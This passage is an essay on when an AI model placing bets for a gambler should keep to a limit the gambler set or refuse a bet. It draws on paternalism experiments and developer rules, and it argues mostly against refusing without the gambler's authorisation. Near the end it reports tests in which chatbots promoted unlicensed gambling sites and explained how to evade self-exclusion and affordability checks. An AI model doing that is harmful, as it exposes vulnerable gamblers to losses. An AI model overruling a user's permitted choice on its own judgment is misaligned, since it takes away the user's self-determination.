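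The hardest question is whether a gambler who asked an assistant to stop them can withdraw that request after losing. If I promise to do something for a friend, the friend can release me. The assistant's promise was likewise for the gambler's benefit, so the gambler seems entitled to release the assistant. A defender of binding limits would answer that the gambler asked for a promise that would hold even if they later tried to cancel it. If they can cancel it anyway, they never got what they asked for, and they may have started gambling only because they were relying on it.

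I don't think either argument defeats the other, but both count against an assistant that presents a limit as binding and then lets the gambler exceed it. The assistant should say before play starts whether the limit is binding, and then keep to what it said.

A compromise is to let the gambler tighten a limit at once but loosen it only from the next day. This is in effect a binding limit for three bets that take a few minutes, but only a delay for someone who uses a betting account all year, since they can lift the limit when they are calm. Some requests should still take effect immediately, such as when the gambler typed $10 but meant $100, or when the odds have changed, because the gambler never authorised a refusal in those situations.

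### Refusing without permission

Without authorisation, an assistant that declines the bet is relying on its own view of what the gambler should do. Most people seem reluctant to override someone else's choice in this way, even when they know it is a mistake. In *Free to Fail?* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023), more than 14,000 Americans took part in two experiments in which they could intervene in a stranger's decision. The stranger was about to choose an even chance of $10 over a certain $4 because they misunderstood the odds, and would have preferred the $4 had they known them. More than 80 per cent of those who could correct the stranger did so, but only about a third of those who could take the choice away did. When others had to choose for the stranger, about 70 per cent picked the $4, so many people thought the $4 was better for the stranger but would not force it on them.

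That case is easier than the gambler's, because the participants knew what the stranger would want if the stranger had the facts right. The naive gambler's decision to start gambling is similar, but the bet after a first loss is not, since the gambler would still place it with a correct forecast. I expect even less support for overruling that bet, though the experiments didn't test this.

People who do restrict others may not be protecting them from temptation. In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020), participants decided which combinations of earlier and later payments a stranger could choose from. Many removed the impatient options, although they could have sent advice instead, and they generally believed that this helped. If the temptation of immediate money had worried them, they should have restricted less when every payment was delayed, but they restricted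 slightly more. More patient participants demanded more patience from strangers, and participants wrongly assumed that strangers would choose much as they would. They were somewhat more lenient with strangers who said they were happy with their impatience.

A developer who decides when an assistant should stop a gambler could make the same error. One who dislikes gambling would probably want to block the plan as well as the bets that break it, and might describe this as respecting what the gambler really wants.

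Sunstein (2024), in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, argues more hopefully that AI could help people who lack information or have biases that harm their future selves, provided they keep a high degree of freedom of choice. Sunstein also warns that self-interested companies could use the same tools to exploit those weaknesses, as a casino's assistant might.

Concern about harm to the gambler's future self doesn't clearly favour stopping them. In the three-bet example the coin is fair, so playing on loses the future gambler no money on average, while a binding limit makes the gambler who has just lost worse off. In a real casino every extra bet loses money on average, so the case for stopping is stronger there.

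Sunstein's *Liberal AI* (2026) argues that such tools can preserve autonomy while correcting biases. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* objects that the traditional reason for letting people choose, that they know best, weakens if AI knows better. That reason still partly holds for the three-bet gambler. The assistant may know better how the evening will go, but it has no special knowledge of which of the gambler's two choices should count.

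An unauthorised refusal is easiest to defend when the gambler would, at that moment, rather stop than have the evening that will actually follow if they play on. This is never true of the three-bet gambler after a first loss, but it is true at every point for the one-cent gambler who will play until they are broke. The one-cent gambler would leave if they believed they would go broke, so a refusal helps only if they reject a correct forecast. Since most people leave casinos eventually, the assistant would need good evidence about this particular person, more than a model that predicts ruin.

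### What developers' rules allow

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an assistant may push back when a request seems to go against the user's best interests, but it should respect the user's final decision. It could therefore give a gambler a forecast or a reminder, but it could not refuse without authorisation.

The same rules make it hard for an assistant to offer a binding limit on its own. A user's later instruction supersedes an earlier one, so on a plain reading "place the bet" cancels "don't let me bet after a loss". When an assistant acts for someone over several steps, OpenAI also requires an agreed scope, which can include a maximum cost. The assistant must always stop at that maximum and ask, even if going further seems to be in the user's interest. The user can then approve more, so the limit creates a pause but can be revised.

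A binding limit has to come from someone with more authority than the user, which in these rules can be the developer who builds a product on the model. In one example, a developer tells the assistant to give a student hints and not solutions, and the assistant keeps to this when the student asks it to ignore the instruction. A developer could build a betting app with limits that hold in the same way, and a gambler could choose the app for that reason. But a casino that builds its own assistant would have the same authority over how the assistant treats users, which is the risk Sunstein describes.

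Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. According to Lawfare, the new version published in 2026 lists at least fourteen values for the model to weigh "in no particular order", including people's right to self-determination and individual wellbeing. These two values don't settle whether an assistant should stop the gambler. An assistant could respect the gambler's self-determination either by enforcing the limit they chose or by placing the bet they now want, and the dispute about which choice counts is partly a dispute about their wellbeing.

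Tests of real chatbots have found more basic failures. *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) reports a two-week test of seven chatbots in ten European countries, in which Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok promoted unlicensed gambling sites and ways around self-exclusion schemes. In a British test of five chatbots, described in eWeek's *AI Chatbots Point Users to Illegal Gambling Sites, Investigation Finds*, only two mentioned support services for gambling addiction, and some explained how to get past checks meant to flag people who gamble beyond their means.

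Self-exclusion is a limit the gambler agreed to beforehand, so a chatbot that explains how to evade it helps them act on the later choice over the earlier one, probably without anyone having decided that it should. These tests measured how chatbots answered requests for casinos and ways to get around the rules. They don't show how an assistant would respond to someone who had planned to stop and now wanted one more bet.

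### Where addiction changes the answer

The three-bet gambler has no craving. If a gambler has the kind of cue-driven craving that Bernheim and Rangel describe, their next bet is poor evidence of what they want, even on the view that the choice in the moment normally has priority. The assistant therefore needs some way to tell whether a gambler has such a craving.

Chasing losses doesn't show that a gambler is acting on a craving, since gamblers without one do it too. Playing on after wins as well as losses is a better sign. Another is asking the assistant, while at the table, to stop them and then trying to bet a minute later. In that case the assistant would have good reason to hold off on placing the bet, ask the gambler what they want, and tell them about self-exclusion and support services.

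An assistant will sometimes misjudge whether to stop a gambler. Stopping the three-bet gambler after a first loss costs them about $1.60 by their own valuation at the time, while continuing to place bets for someone with an addiction could cost them their savings. When the signs are mixed and the stakes are large for the person, the assistant should pause and ask before it places the next bet, though the same pause would be a nuisance over a $10 coin toss.
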